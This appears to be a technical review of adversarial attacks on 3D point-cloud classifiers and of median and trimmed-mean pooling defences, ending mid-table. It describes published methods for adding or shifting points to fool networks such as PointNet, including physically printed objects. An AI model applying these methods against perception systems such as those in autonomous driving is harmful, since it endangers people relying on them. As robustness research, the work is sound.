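# Adversarial robustness of point-cloud classifiers and robust aggregation defences

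## Point clouds, pooling and the ways an attacker can change the input

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that records the surface of an object or a scene. A point-cloud classifier is a neural network that takes a point cloud and returns a label, such as chair, airplane or sofa. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomous driving and augmented reality among the safety-critical uses, and cites many attacks in which adding, deleting or modifying a few points makes the classifier return the wrong label. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier still gives the correct label when someone deliberately changes the input.

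Many point-cloud classifiers condense the whole cloud into one vector by taking the maximum of each feature across all points, so a single extreme value can set an entry of that vector. One family of defences therefore keeps most of the network unchanged but replaces the maximum with a median, a trimmed mean or another statistic that a few extreme values cannot shift far.

### Where the points come from

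Each point in a point cloud is a triple (x, y, z), sometimes with a colour or a surface direction attached. Some clouds are made from CAD models, which store a surface as a mesh of flat faces, by a program that scatters points over those faces. Others come from depth cameras such as Microsoft's Kinect, used mostly indoors, or from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and is used for most outdoor scans. In *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation*, Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran (2026) describe the flaws in real scans: holes where one object hides another, uneven density, spurious "ghost" points, and jitter in the position of genuine points.

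The two most important datasets here fall on either side of this divide. *3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014) introduced ModelNet, a large collection of CAD models. Its 40-class version, ModelNet40, has 12,311 models, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. The objects are complete, free of noise and already separate from their surroundings. Each test object accounts for about 0.04 percentage points of accuracy, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between two networks amounts to a handful of objects.

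Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, thought this too easy and made ScanObjectNN from real indoor scans. It has 2,902 objects in 15 classes, picked by hand from 700 scenes. The easiest of its several versions contains only the object's own points. Another keeps whatever background falls inside the object's bounding box. The hardest, PB_T50_RS, shifts, rotates and rescales the box before cutting, so a cloud may lack part of the object and include part of the neighbouring furniture. This procedure draws several samples per object, so the version is larger, with 11,416 training and 2,882 test clouds according to *Let Images Give You More* (2022).

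### The common form of the classifier

A file has to list the points of a cloud in some order, but the order carries no information. A cloud of 1,024 points can be listed in 1,024! orders, all describing the same object, so a classifier should return the same label for every one. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (Xie and Tong, 2025) calls this property permutation invariance and defines it as f(ΠX) = f(X), where X is the list of points and Π is any reordering.

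One might simply sort the points first. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, argue that this cannot fully work, because no ordering of points in space is stable: nudge a point slightly and it may jump to a distant place in the list. Their alternative was to process each point separately and then combine the results with a function that ignores order. In the notation used from here on,

F(P) = head( agg { h(x) : x ∈ P } ).

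Here h is the feature map, a learned function that turns one point into a vector whose coordinates are called channels. The aggregator, agg, combines the vectors of all the points into a single vector of the same length, a step usually called pooling. The head is the last few layers, which turn the pooled vector into one score per class. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly more general version in which the feature map may use several points at once, provided that reordering the input only reorders its output.

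PointNet is the simplest serious instance and will be the running case. Its steps on ModelNet40 are these:

- A program samples 1,024 points from the mesh, with larger faces getting more points, and scales the cloud to fit in a sphere of radius 1.
- A small network, the same for every point, passes each triple through layers of size 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024. The result is a table with 1,024 rows (points) and 1,024 columns (channels).
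- Max pooling keeps the largest entry in each column.
- The head, with layers of size 512 and 256, turns those 1,024 numbers into 40 class scores.

Suppose three points have the two-channel feature vectors (1, 4), (3, 2) and (2, 2). Taking the maximum in each channel gives the pooled vector (3, 4). Its first entry comes from the second point and its second from the first point, so the third point has no effect. Adding a fourth point with features (9, 0) would change the pooled vector to (9, 4), because 9 is larger than the other points' first entries.

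Max pooling was adopted for its accuracy on clean data. In an experiment on ModelNet40, Qi and colleagues fed the raw list of coordinates to an ordinary network, which got 24.2% of the labels right, or 45.0% when the list was sorted. A recurrent network, which reads the points one after another, reached 78.5%. Order-independent pooling reached 83.0% with a learned weighted sum, 83.8% with a plain average and 87.1% with the maximum. The comparison did not include adversarial attacks, although the same work tested the network against random outliers and missing points.

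The 87.1% is for the plain version just described. The full PointNet, at 89.2%, also contains two alignment networks. Each computes a matrix from the whole cloud and applies it to every point, the first to the points' coordinates and the second to their features. Both networks are small PointNets with their own max-pooling step, so an attacker who inserts one point can change the matrices and, through them, the features of all the other points. Only in the plain version are the features of the honest points unaffected by the attacker's points.

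### Networks that pool more than once

PointNet processes each point independently of its neighbours, so it misses local shape. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) fixes this by using PointNet as a building block. The network picks spread-out points as centres, each the farthest from those already chosen, and gathers the points within a fixed radius of each centre. It then runs a small PointNet, including max pooling, on each neighbourhood. This produces a smaller cloud whose points carry richer features, and the network repeats the procedure until a single vector remains.

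Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, kept all the points and linked each one to its 20 nearest neighbours instead. Their network, DGCNN, computes a feature for every link from the point's position and the offset to its neighbour, then takes the maximum over the 20 links in each channel. It has four such layers. After each one, it recomputes the nearest neighbours by distance between feature vectors, so two wingtips at opposite ends of an airplane can become neighbours. After all four layers, it pools over the whole cloud with 1,024 channels, as in PointNet.

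In plain PointNet, an inserted point adds one row to the feature table and leaves the others unchanged. DGCNN pools locally, so the same point can enter the neighbourhoods of many original points and change their rows too, and after four layers the change may have spread to many more points. A final aggregator that tolerates 100 bad feature vectors therefore won't necessarily tolerate 100 bad points.

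Newer backbones mix information between points even more freely. Transformers let every part of the cloud draw on every other part through learned weights (attention). Point-BERT, a transformer from 2022, cuts the cloud into patches and converts each patch to a vector with a small PointNet. Point Transformer V3 arranges the points along a space-filling curve and applies attention within stretches of that curve. Other backbones use sequence models such as Mamba, whose computation grows only linearly with the number of points. The table gives clean accuracies in per cent, collected by Kamal and colleagues.

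| Network | Year | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 2017 | 89.2 | 68.2 |
| PointNet++ | 2017 | 90.7 | 77.9 |
| DGCNN | 2019 | 93.5 | 78.1 |
| Point-BERT | 2022 | 93.8 | 83.1 |
| PointNeXt | 2022 | 94.0 | 87.7 |
| ReCon++ | 2024 | 95.0 | 95.3 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, DGCNN's 93.5% uses 2,048 points, while Wang and colleagues report 92.9% with the usual 1,024. Still, the rows show clearly enough that newer designs have gained little on CAD models since 2019 but a lot on real scans. The sequence models fit this pattern. *Efficient RWKV-based Representation Learning for 3D Point Clouds* (2026) lists Mamba3D at 94.4% on ModelNet40.

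It is less clear how much of the gain comes from architecture. *Pointy* (2026) trained old and new networks under one fixed regime and found that PointNet matched the more recent PointMLP at 91.6% on ModelNet40, a point ahead of the best transformer in the comparison. PointNet++ led on ScanObjectNN with 81.7%. The regime had no learning-rate schedule and no tuning, which probably hurts transformers more than the others, so the ranking is somewhat uncertain. DGCNN is also still in use, and *MS-Point* (2026) reports 93.6% on ModelNet40 with a DGCNN backbone and 94.3% with a transformer. These results suggest that PointNet and DGCNN, the usual test models in robustness papers, are less outdated than their dates imply, at least in clean accuracy. Clean accuracy does not show whether a robustness result carries over to a transformer.

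Classifiers trained on CAD models can lose much of their accuracy on scans, even without an attacker. Uy and colleagues trained networks on ModelNet40 and tested them on ScanObjectNN with the background removed, using the 11 classes that the datasets share. PointNet's accuracy was 42.3% on the mildest version of the test set and 31.1% on the harshest. The best network, DGCNN, reached just under 50%.

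### Two budgets

Any claim of robustness needs a limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Without one, the attacker could replace the chair with a table, and the correct label would change too. The two most common limits in the literature measure quite different things.

The first counts changed points and does not care how far they go. Zhang and colleagues define the distance between a cloud P and its altered version P′ as

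d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|,

where |P| is the number of points in P and P ∩ P′ is the set of points that appear unchanged in both. Start from n points. Adding t new ones gives (n + t) − n = t. Deleting t gives n − (n − t) = t. Moving t of them to new places also gives n − (n − t) = t. An attacker who mixes the operations, with a additions and b deletions, pays only the larger of a and b, because a deletion paired with an addition counts as one replaced point. An attack under this budget is a contamination attack. (Zhang and colleagues speak of addition, deletion, modification and, for any mixture, perturbation attacks.)

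The second budget covers shift attacks, in which the attacker can move every point by a small amount. The number of points stays the same, and no coordinate may change by more than ε. Sun and colleagues use ε = 0.05 as a standard setting, with coordinates scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each point therefore stays within a cube centred on its original position, with sides of 0.1 (a twentieth of the full range), and moves at most about 0.087. A variant limits the combined size of all the movements (the square root of the sum of their squares), which lets the attacker concentrate most of the movement on a few important points.

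Take a cloud of four points:

P = { (−0.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0), (0, −0.5, 0) }.

If only the last point moves, to (0, 0, 1), the count is 1, the smallest change possible. But one coordinate has moved by a full unit, twenty times the shift budget of 0.05. If we instead add 0.01 to the x-coordinate of every point in the original P, the largest movement is 0.01, well inside the budget, and the shape looks identical. But the count is 4, because none of the original points is in the new cloud. With 1,024 points, the same shift would give a count of 1,024.

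The count is also a strange measure of resemblance because two random samples of the same CAD chair will have practically no points in common, so they lie about as far apart as the formula allows. The shift budget cannot measure an added point, because there is no original point to compare it with. Real scanners produce both kinds of change, with ghost points corresponding to the count and jitter to the shift. A defence that discards a few outlying points may not help when every point has moved slightly.

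Other distances don't separate the two as clearly. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, compare clouds of different sizes by Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that the points' mass must travel to turn one cloud into the other. Moving one point out of 1,024 by a full unit gives a distance of about 0.001, which is less than the distance from shifting the entire cloud by 0.01. This measure suits their question of how a network trained on small clouds behaves on large ones. If it were used to measure attacks, a single distant outlier would count as almost no change.

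### What the attacker knows, and three accuracies

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can compute exactly how each coordinate of each point affects the class scores. A black-box attacker can only submit clouds and see the predictions. Even a white-box attack can be weak if it ignores a defence placed in front of the network. An attack designed to account for the defence is called adaptive, and Sun and colleagues broke two published defences with adaptive attacks.

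Three numbers describe a classifier. The first, clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered test clouds that it labels correctly. On ModelNet40, this share somewhat overstates networks' performance because common classes count for more. PointNet's 89.2% falls to 86.2% when every class has equal weight.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of clouds that the classifier still labels correctly after particular attacks within a stated budget. Sun and colleagues call this adversarial accuracy, and they call accuracy on unaltered clouds nominal accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst attack, because an untried attack may still cause the classifier to mislabel a cloud that it labelled correctly under the attacks tested. A shift budget allows infinitely many altered clouds, so they can't all be tested.

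Certified accuracy comes from the other side. It is the share of test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is also a proof that no change within the budget can alter the label. The proof covers every cloud in the budget, so it makes no assumption about how clever or well-informed the attacker is. It gives a lower bound, because a cloud without a proof may be perfectly safe. For the same network, the same test clouds and the same budget,

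certified accuracy ≤ accuracy against the worst attack ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 clean clouds correctly, an attack makes it mislabel 40 of those, and a proof guarantees the labels of 30 of the remaining 50. Accuracy against the worst attack is then between 30% and 50%. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof would raise the lower one. These bounds apply only if both figures refer to the same attack budget. For example, a certificate against 50 replaced points gives no lower bound on accuracy when all 1,024 points have shifted by 0.05.

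## How inserted and shifted points change the prediction of a max-pooling network

In PointNet without alignment networks, the head receives 1,024 pooled numbers, each a feature value of one point. An attacker can change the label by moving the points that supply those numbers or by inserting points with larger feature values.

### Critical points

Let h_j(x) be channel j of the feature vector at point x, and let u_j be the largest value of h_j over the whole cloud. A point is critical if it supplies u_j for at least one channel. There are 1,024 channels, so a subset of at most 1,024 points, one per channel, gives the same pooled vector and class scores as the full cloud. In a cloud of 1,024 points, every point could in principle be needed, each supplying one channel. In a cloud of 2,048 points, at least half can be removed without changing the scores, and usually more than half, because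 one point can supply many channels.

Deleting a non-critical point leaves the output exactly as it was. Moving one also changes nothing, provided that its new position x satisfies

h_j(x) ≤ u_j for every channel j.

Qi and colleagues used the term "upper-bound shape" for the region where any number of points can be added without changing the prediction.

A point z inserted outside that region changes the pooled value in each channel j from u_j to max(u_j, h_j(z)), so it can raise values but never lower them. To lower a channel's value, the attacker has to move or delete the point that supplies the maximum, and the value then falls no further than the next largest in the cloud. That value often comes from a close neighbour on the surface with nearly the same features, so the fall tends to be small.

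The three points in the earlier example have features (1, 4), (3, 2) and (2, 2), so their pooled vector is (3, 4). Suppose the head predicts "chair" when the second pooled number is larger and "table" when the first is. Deleting the second point lowers the pooled vector to (2, 4), and the prediction remains "chair". Inserting the point with features (9, 0) makes the pooled vector (9, 4), which changes the prediction to "table".

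The attacker controls only a point's three coordinates, which determine all 1,024 channels, so many combinations of features are out of reach. But PointNet's layers apply linear maps and replace negative results with zero, so along any straight line away from the object, each channel eventually levels off or grows linearly with distance. Unless something limits the coordinates, the attacker can use one faraway point to push the growing channels as high as they like.

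In practice, inserting points lowers accuracy much more than deleting them. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, trained PointNet on ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points and got 89.95% clean accuracy. Deleting the 100 points with the most influence on the output reduced this to 87.88%, while adding 100 points at optimised positions reduced it to 11.59%. A better choice of deletions might do more damage, but it would have to lower accuracy by about another 76 percentage points to match the insertions.

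These exact statements about non-critical points hold only for plain PointNet, because the alignment networks of the full version do their own pooling.

### Searching for a small change that flips the label

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a target class t and looks for an altered cloud P′ that minimises

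max(0, max_{i≠t} Z_i(P′) − Z_t(P′)) + λ · D(P, P′).

Z_i is the network's score for class i. The first term measures how far the target class trails the leading class, and it becomes zero once the target leads. D measures the change to the cloud, and λ sets the price of that change. If λ is too high the attack fails, and if it is too low the change becomes conspicuous, so Xiang and colleagues searched for a good value by repeated halving and kept the smallest successful change. They used three measures:

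- L2, for shifted points, is the square root of the sum of all squared movements.
- Chamfer takes each point of the altered cloud, finds the squared distance to the nearest original point, and averages these values.
- Hausdorff takes the largest of the same values instead of the average.

The experiment used 25 test objects from each of ModelNet40's ten largest classes and targeted the other nine classes for each object, for a total of 2,250 attacks on PointNet. Shifting points succeeded in every attack, with an average L2 change of 0.30. If that change were spread evenly over 1,024 points, each point would move less than 0.01, in an object that fits in a sphere of radius 1.

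Adding points is harder to set up, because a new point could start anywhere. Xiang and colleagues placed the new points exactly on top of existing ones, preferably critical ones, which is convenient because a duplicate leaves every maximum unchanged. They then optimised the new points' positions and ignored those that had barely moved. These attacks also succeeded every time, adding an average of 88 points under the Hausdorff measure and 51 under Chamfer.

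They also tried adding one to three compact shapes without changing the original object. To choose where to put the shapes, they took eight objects of the target class, collected the 32 most important critical points of each, and grouped these points by position. The largest groups became the starting clusters, each with 32 points. The optimiser then adjusted the clusters to make the network predict the target class, while keeping each one small and close to the object. In a second version, each shape was an airplane of 64 points, scaled to three-tenths of its original size, which the optimiser could deform only slightly. The table gives success rates in per cent.

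| Shapes added | Clusters | Miniature airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 97.3 |

A single cluster had to be big, with an average width of 0.54. With three, the average width fell to 0.18.

All of these are white-box results, and the altered clouds carried over poorly to other networks. On a second PointNet that differed only in its random starting weights, the shifted clouds caused an error (into any wrong class, not only the target) in 5.5% of cases, and clouds with three added clusters did so in 48.3%. On DGCNN the corresponding rates were 1.9% and 16.9%. Apparently, an attack that needs many tiny movements is tuned to one set of weights, while badly placed clusters mislead networks more generally.

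### Why a few points fly off, and how to stop them

The success rates say nothing about how the altered clouds look, and many of them have stray points hanging in the air. Part of the reason is max pooling itself: only the critical points affect the scores, so the optimiser has most to gain from moving those. The rest comes from the way the three measures price a movement. Compare one point that moves 0.5 away from a cloud of 1,024 with a change that leaves every point 0.05 from its original position and from the nearest original point:

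| Change | L2 | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00024 | 0.25 |
| Every point moves by 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The single outlier measures about a third as much as the general shift under L2 distance and about a tenth as much under Chamfer distance, but 100 times as much under Hausdorff distance. Xiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their pictures, where using Chamfer distance produced fewer added points but more obvious outliers.

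Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, built the GeoA3 attack to avoid this. They argue that people notice spikes on a point cloud more readily than noise in a photograph, because a cloud has no texture or shading to mask them. GeoA3 moves points to reach a target class while penalising Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and changes in local curvature.

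The curvature term in GeoA3 measures how closely the directions from a point to its 16 nearest neighbours align, on average, with the surface normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. On a flat patch, the neighbours lie at right angles to the normal, so the value is near 0. If the point rises off the surface, the directions tilt towards the normal and the value grows towards 1. GeoA3 penalises the squared difference between this value and the one at the nearest original point, so the penalty is large for a lone spike but small for a gentle bulge shared by many points.

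Wen and colleagues tested how much each attack depended on outliers by deleting the most isolated 1% of points, about ten per cloud, and classifying the clouds again. All the attacks below had succeeded every time against PointNet before the deletion.

| Attack | Success after deleting 1% |
|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, shifted points | 1.42% |
| GeoA3 without the Hausdorff term | 24.51% |
| GeoA3 without the curvature term | 53.85% |
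| GeoA3 without the Chamfer term | 82.17% |
| GeoA3, all three terms | 83.47% |

The older attack therefore relied almost entirely on about ten points, even though its L2 penalty covered all 1,024. GeoA3 also uses a loss that keeps strengthening the misclassification after the target class has the highest score, but this isn't the main cause of the difference. When Wen and colleagues gave the older attack the same loss, its success rate after deletion was still only 3.21%.

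They also showed online participants the original cloud with one altered version from each attack and asked which looked closer to the original. In 1,500 trials, 128 people chose GeoA3's version 82% of the time. The other attack leaves visible spikes, so this result does not establish that people would fail to notice GeoA3's changes without that comparison.

### Changing as few points as possible

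The opposite approach allows visible changes to some points but changes as few points as possible. The number of changed points corresponds to the contamination budget. Liu, Yu and Su (2019) tested a simple attack of this kind in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*. In each of ten rounds, they moved the most influential point by 0.5 along each axis. The attack moved at most ten points and changed PointNet's answer for 56.4% of the ModelNet40 clouds that it had classified correctly, compared with 9.8% for PointNet++.

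Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, put the count into the objective. Each point i gets a switch a_i, which is 1 if the attacker moves the point and 0 if not, and a movement e_i. The attack minimises

λ₁ · (number of switches that are 1) + λ₂ · D(P, P′) + (margin by which the true class still leads).

Finding the best combination of switches exactly is computationally hard, so Kim and colleagues let each switch take any value between 0 and 1 and replaced the count with the sum of their values. They started every switch at random very close to 0 or 1, ran 250 gradient steps, and then moved only the points whose switches had not reached 0. To add points instead, they appended copies of existing points and allowed only the copies to move.

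On ModelNet40, this attack changed PointNet's answer in 89.4% of cases and moved an average of 36 of the 1,024 points. Adding points worked about as well, with 89.0% success and 38 points. Results were similar on ScanObjectNN objects with background (91.7% with 34 points moved). For comparison, Kim and colleagues adapted Xiang and colleagues' shift attack to accept any wrong label. This version moved 967 points and succeeded in 85.9% of cases. The original attack had succeeded every time at the harder task of reaching a chosen class, so the rerun probably gave it less optimisation, and the difference in success rate means little. The difference in the number of points moved is more meaningful.

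About half the points the attack selected were critical points, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. The attack started from random switches and used no list of critical points, so this overlap is decent evidence that the network is especially vulnerable at those points.

Other networks were harder to attack. Against PointNet++, the attack succeeded 88.8% of the time and used 59 points on average. DGCNN was the most resistant, with a success rate of 62.2% using 107 points. Against PointASNL, a 2020 network that adjusts its sampled points to cope with noise, the attack succeeded 72.2% of the time using 45 points.

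Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, reduced the number to one. They arrived at the idea by accident. They had tried to picture what PointNet regards as a typical car by adjusting a cloud to maximise the car score, and instead of a better car they got a handful of points shooting outwards while the rest stayed put. Their attack turns this into a method:

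1. Score every point's contribution to the current prediction by integrated gradients. This technique moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual cloud, adds up the gradients of the class score on the way, and multiplies the result by the total change in the input.
2. Select the point with the highest contribution and set the gradients of all the others to zero.
3. Move the selected point, step by step, so as to lower the score of the predicted class.
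4. Every 25 steps, check the average score. If it has risen, add random noise to the point's position.
5. Stop when the label changes. Give up after a fixed number of steps, or when the score no longer responds to noise.

The attack changed PointNet's prediction on 98.7% of correctly classified ModelNet40 clouds, but on only 56.1% without the noise. Tan and Kotthaus attribute this drop to the optimiser getting stuck. Max pooling makes that likely, because once the moving point no longer supplies the maximum in any channel, it has no gradient to follow. Ranking points by ordinary gradients instead of integrated gradients lowered the success rate to 82.5%.

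One point was also enough to change the prediction for 99.1% of clouds with PointNet++ and 90.9% with DGCNN, which seems to conflict with DGCNN's resistance to Kim and colleagues' attack. Most of the discrepancy arises because that attack penalised every movement, while the one-point attack had no distance penalty. The point's average distance from the nearest original point was about 0.85 on PointNet, 1.7 on DGCNN and 16 on PointNet++, the last far outside the sphere that contains the object. Rejecting clouds with points outside that sphere would presumably stop most of the attacks on PointNet++. The results show how little these networks limit the influence of one point, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker could do within sensible coordinates.

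Making the network predict a chosen class with one point is also much harder. The success rate on PointNet was 58.5% when the target was the second most likely class, 20.9% for a random class and 6.3% for the least likely one. A companion attack that starts with one point and adds another after each failure succeeded at least 97% of the time in all three cases, using 5 to 13 points on average.

### Projected gradient descent

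The standard test under a shift budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It fixes the largest allowed movement ε in advance and looks for the most damaging cloud within it:

1. Start from the original cloud.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss with respect to every coordinate of every point. The loss grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct label.
3. Change each coordinate by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
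4. Project back into the budget: any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value returns to exactly ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 10 to 200 times.

In one line, with P_0 for the original cloud and "clip" for the fourth step,

P_{k+1} = clip( P_k + α · sign(gradient of the loss at P_k) ).

With a limit of ε = 0.05 and a step size of α = 0.01, a coordinate that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after five steps and stays there. If the budget instead limits the combined movement of the whole cloud, each step follows the gradient rather than only its sign, and the projection shrinks the total movement to the allowed size, so points with large gradients move much further than the others. Liu and colleagues observed that this produces outliers and that a separate limit for each point does not.

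Liu and colleagues used close relatives of PGD in their experiments. With a setting of 0.05 per point, a single step changed PointNet's prediction for 40.0% of the clouds, and ten steps changed it for 88.1%. The rates for PointNet++ were 31.0% and 96.6%, so the more elaborate network was more vulnerable to the ten-step attack. In another variant, they returned each moved point to the mesh triangle it came from. The altered cloud was then still a sample of the original surface, so a defence can't detect the change by checking whether points lie on the object. This attack still worked on about a quarter of the clouds for both networks.

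### Does max pooling hide points from the attacker?

Liu and colleagues also concluded that point-cloud networks are inherently more robust than image networks, because points can be discarded and because max pooling shields some of them from gradient-based attacks. A point that does not supply the maximum in any channel has zero gradient, so these attacks cannot move it. If a defence then deletes the points that did move, the remaining points supply the maxima and still trace the object's shape.

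A hidden point, which supplies no channel's maximum, has zero gradient, but this can change after each step of an attack. Suppose the critical point for a channel has the value 3.0 and a hidden point has 2.9. If a step lowers the first value to 2.8, the hidden point supplies the channel's maximum and has a gradient in the next step. This may partly explain why ten steps worked so much better than one. An attacker also doesn't need the hidden points. Kim and colleagues needed only 36 points, Tan and Kotthaus needed only one, and an attacker who inserts points can ignore the original ones.

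In one comparison, changing a single point altered PointNet's predictions more often than changing a single pixel altered an image network's. Tan and Kotthaus applied their one-point attack to ResNet18, a common image network, trained on handwritten digits. The attack changed the prediction in 1.2% of cases when pixels had to keep valid grey values and in 51.7% when they could take any value, compared with 98.7% for PointNet. A pixel has a fixed position and a limited range of values, but PointNet accepts points with any coordinates.

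Some of the 2026 results hint that hidden points interfere with PGD. Alonso and colleagues ran 20-step PGD with a limit on each coordinate, using PointNet's own gradients, and accuracy on ModelNet40 fell to 11.35%. A version that averaged the gradients of several substitute networks and added momentum reduced it to 2.35%. Substitute gradients would normally do less damage than the network's own, as they did on DGCNN, where accuracy was 39.22% with substitute gradients and 7.50% with its own. The momentum may account for some of the gap on PointNet, but the substitute gradients may also do more damage because they move points to which PointNet gives no gradient. If so, max pooling makes PointNet look somewhat more robust under PGD than it is.

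Liu and colleagues' claim that hidden points replace deleted ones in the max-pooled features is better supported. It fits well with the drop in the success rate of Xiang and colleagues' attack from 100% to 1.42%, and with the small effect of deleting 100 influential points.

### Results on later networks

Alonso and colleagues tested five networks, all with ordinary training. CurveNet gathers features along paths through neighbouring points. PointMLP is the newest of the five, from 2022. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 in per cent.

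| Network | Clean | 100 points deleted | 100 points added | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.95 | 87.88 | 11.59 | 11.35 |
| PointNet++ | 91.25 | 89.38 | 16.49 | 11.55 |
| DGCNN | 91.41 | 89.22 | 25.69 | 7.50 |
| CurveNet | 90.32 | 89.30 | 0.41 | 63.90 |
| PointMLP | 89.67 | 88.86 | 6.28 | 10.78 |

The added points make up less than 5% of each cloud, yet no network classified more than about a quarter of its test set correctly against them. CurveNet did best under PGD and worst against added points, so a ranking under one budget can be useless under the other. CurveNet's 63.90% accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because PGD depends on informative gradients and a stronger attack might reduce the figure considerably.

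Accuracy was lower on real scans. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, PGD reduced accuracy to below 2% for four of the five networks and to 14.64% for CurveNet. Under attacks that added points, accuracy ranged from 0.76% for PointNet to 32.13% for DGCNN.

None of these models, including PointMLP, is a transformer or a sequence model. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the sparse attack of Kim and colleagues or the one-point attack on those newer backbones. Attention lets a point influence the features of many others before pooling, so there is no obvious reason to expect immunity, but the success rates above can't be assumed to apply.

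### From coordinates to physical objects

All of these attacks edit a list of coordinates. A real-world attacker has to change an object or what the sensor measures, and the scanner then determines which points are sampled. Xiang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how to add scattered points in reality. They chose miniature airplanes partly to imitate small drones hovering around the target, but they did not build the scene.

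Wen and colleagues extended GeoA3 to try to make the surface itself mislead the classifier. They added a penalty to keep the points evenly spread, so that the attack could not work by rearranging the sample. After each step, they also kept only the part of each point's movement that was perpendicular to the surface, which produced dents and bulges. They then fitted a mesh to the altered points and sampled new points from it.

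Most attacks failed after resampling, with success rates of 19.7% on PointNet, 11.2% on PointNet++ and 8.2% on DGCNN. Wen and colleagues picked 15 objects from the successful attacks, 3D-printed them and scanned the prints. Eleven of the scans still fooled PointNet.

The success rate of 11 out of 15, or 73%, applies only to objects whose attacks had already survived resampling. If the 15 were typical of that group, about one object in seven overall would fool PointNet after printing and scanning, though the sample is too small for a precise figure. Still, the prints show that an altered shape can fool the network after a real scan. The test covered single objects and one type of network. Wen and colleagues mention that an altered cloud could also guide a lidar spoofer, a device that feeds false returns to the sensor, but they did not try one, so their experiment does not establish the risk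 to a moving vehicle.

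## How medians, trimmed means and other robust aggregators are computed

Most of the robust aggregators that can replace the maximum work on one channel at a time. For a cloud of 1,024 points, the aggregator reduces the channel's 1,024 values to a single number, which should be close to most of them.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Write the n values of one channel in increasing order as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. Then

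- mean = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n,
- median = the middle value if n is odd, or the average of the two middle values if n is even,
- trimmed mean = (xₖ₊₁ + … + xₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k), which drops the k smallest and the k largest values.

With no trimming (k = 0), the trimmed mean is the ordinary mean, and with the most trimming possible, it is the median. Taking the median of each channel separately gives the coordinate-wise median. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) presents a defence that applies the same trimming rule to the distances between a test input's features and those of labelled examples.

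Suppose a channel has the nine values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and an attacker replaces one 0.2 with 5.

| Aggregator | Original | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 5.00 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

If the attacker used 5,000 instead of 5, the mean would rise to about 556, while the trimmed mean would still be 0.44. The attack changes the trimmed mean only because the new value takes one of the two places at the top, so 0.6 is no longer dropped.

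Computing the mean takes one pass through the values. The median and the trimmed mean are usually computed by sorting, which takes roughly n log n comparisons for n values, or about ten million for 1,024 points in each of 1,024 channels. By comparison, PointNet's last per-point layer needs 134 million multiplications. Graphics processors are less efficient at sorting than at multiplication, but sorting once per cloud is still practical.

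Training uses the gradient of the pooled value with respect to each input, which measures how much the pooled value changes when that input changes slightly. For the mean of n values, every input has gradient 1/n. For the trimmed mean, which drops the k largest and k smallest values, each kept value has gradient 1/(n − 2k) and each dropped value has gradient zero. For the median of an odd number of values, the middle value has gradient 1 and all others have zero, so in each channel only one point passes a gradient back to the feature map, as in max pooling.

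One remedy is soft sorting, which replaces hard ranks with smooth weights so that every value gets some gradient. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, tried a soft-sorted median in graph neural networks, which pool over each node's neighbours, but found that it took too much computation to run at every pooling step.

### Pooling as the minimum of a summed penalty

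The mean and the median both belong to a larger family, the M-estimators. Gould, Hartley and Campbell (2019), in *Deep Declarative Networks*, built pooling layers from this family by defining the pooled value as the solution of an optimisation problem:

y = the u that minimises φ(u − x₁) + … + φ(u − xₙ).

The penalty φ grows with the distance between u and a data value. If φ(z) = ½z², the sum of the penalties is smallest when u is the mean. If φ(z) = |z|, the sum is smallest when u is the median, because moving u towards the side with more values lowers the sum until as many values lie above u as below it.

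Gould and colleagues tested four other penalties. In the table, z is the distance from u to a value, and α sets the distance at which a value starts to count as far away. The last two columns show the results of applying each penalty to the nine values with α = 0.4.

| Penalty | φ(z) | Original | With the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | ½z² if z ≤ α, otherwise α(z − ½α) | 0.39 | 0.47 |
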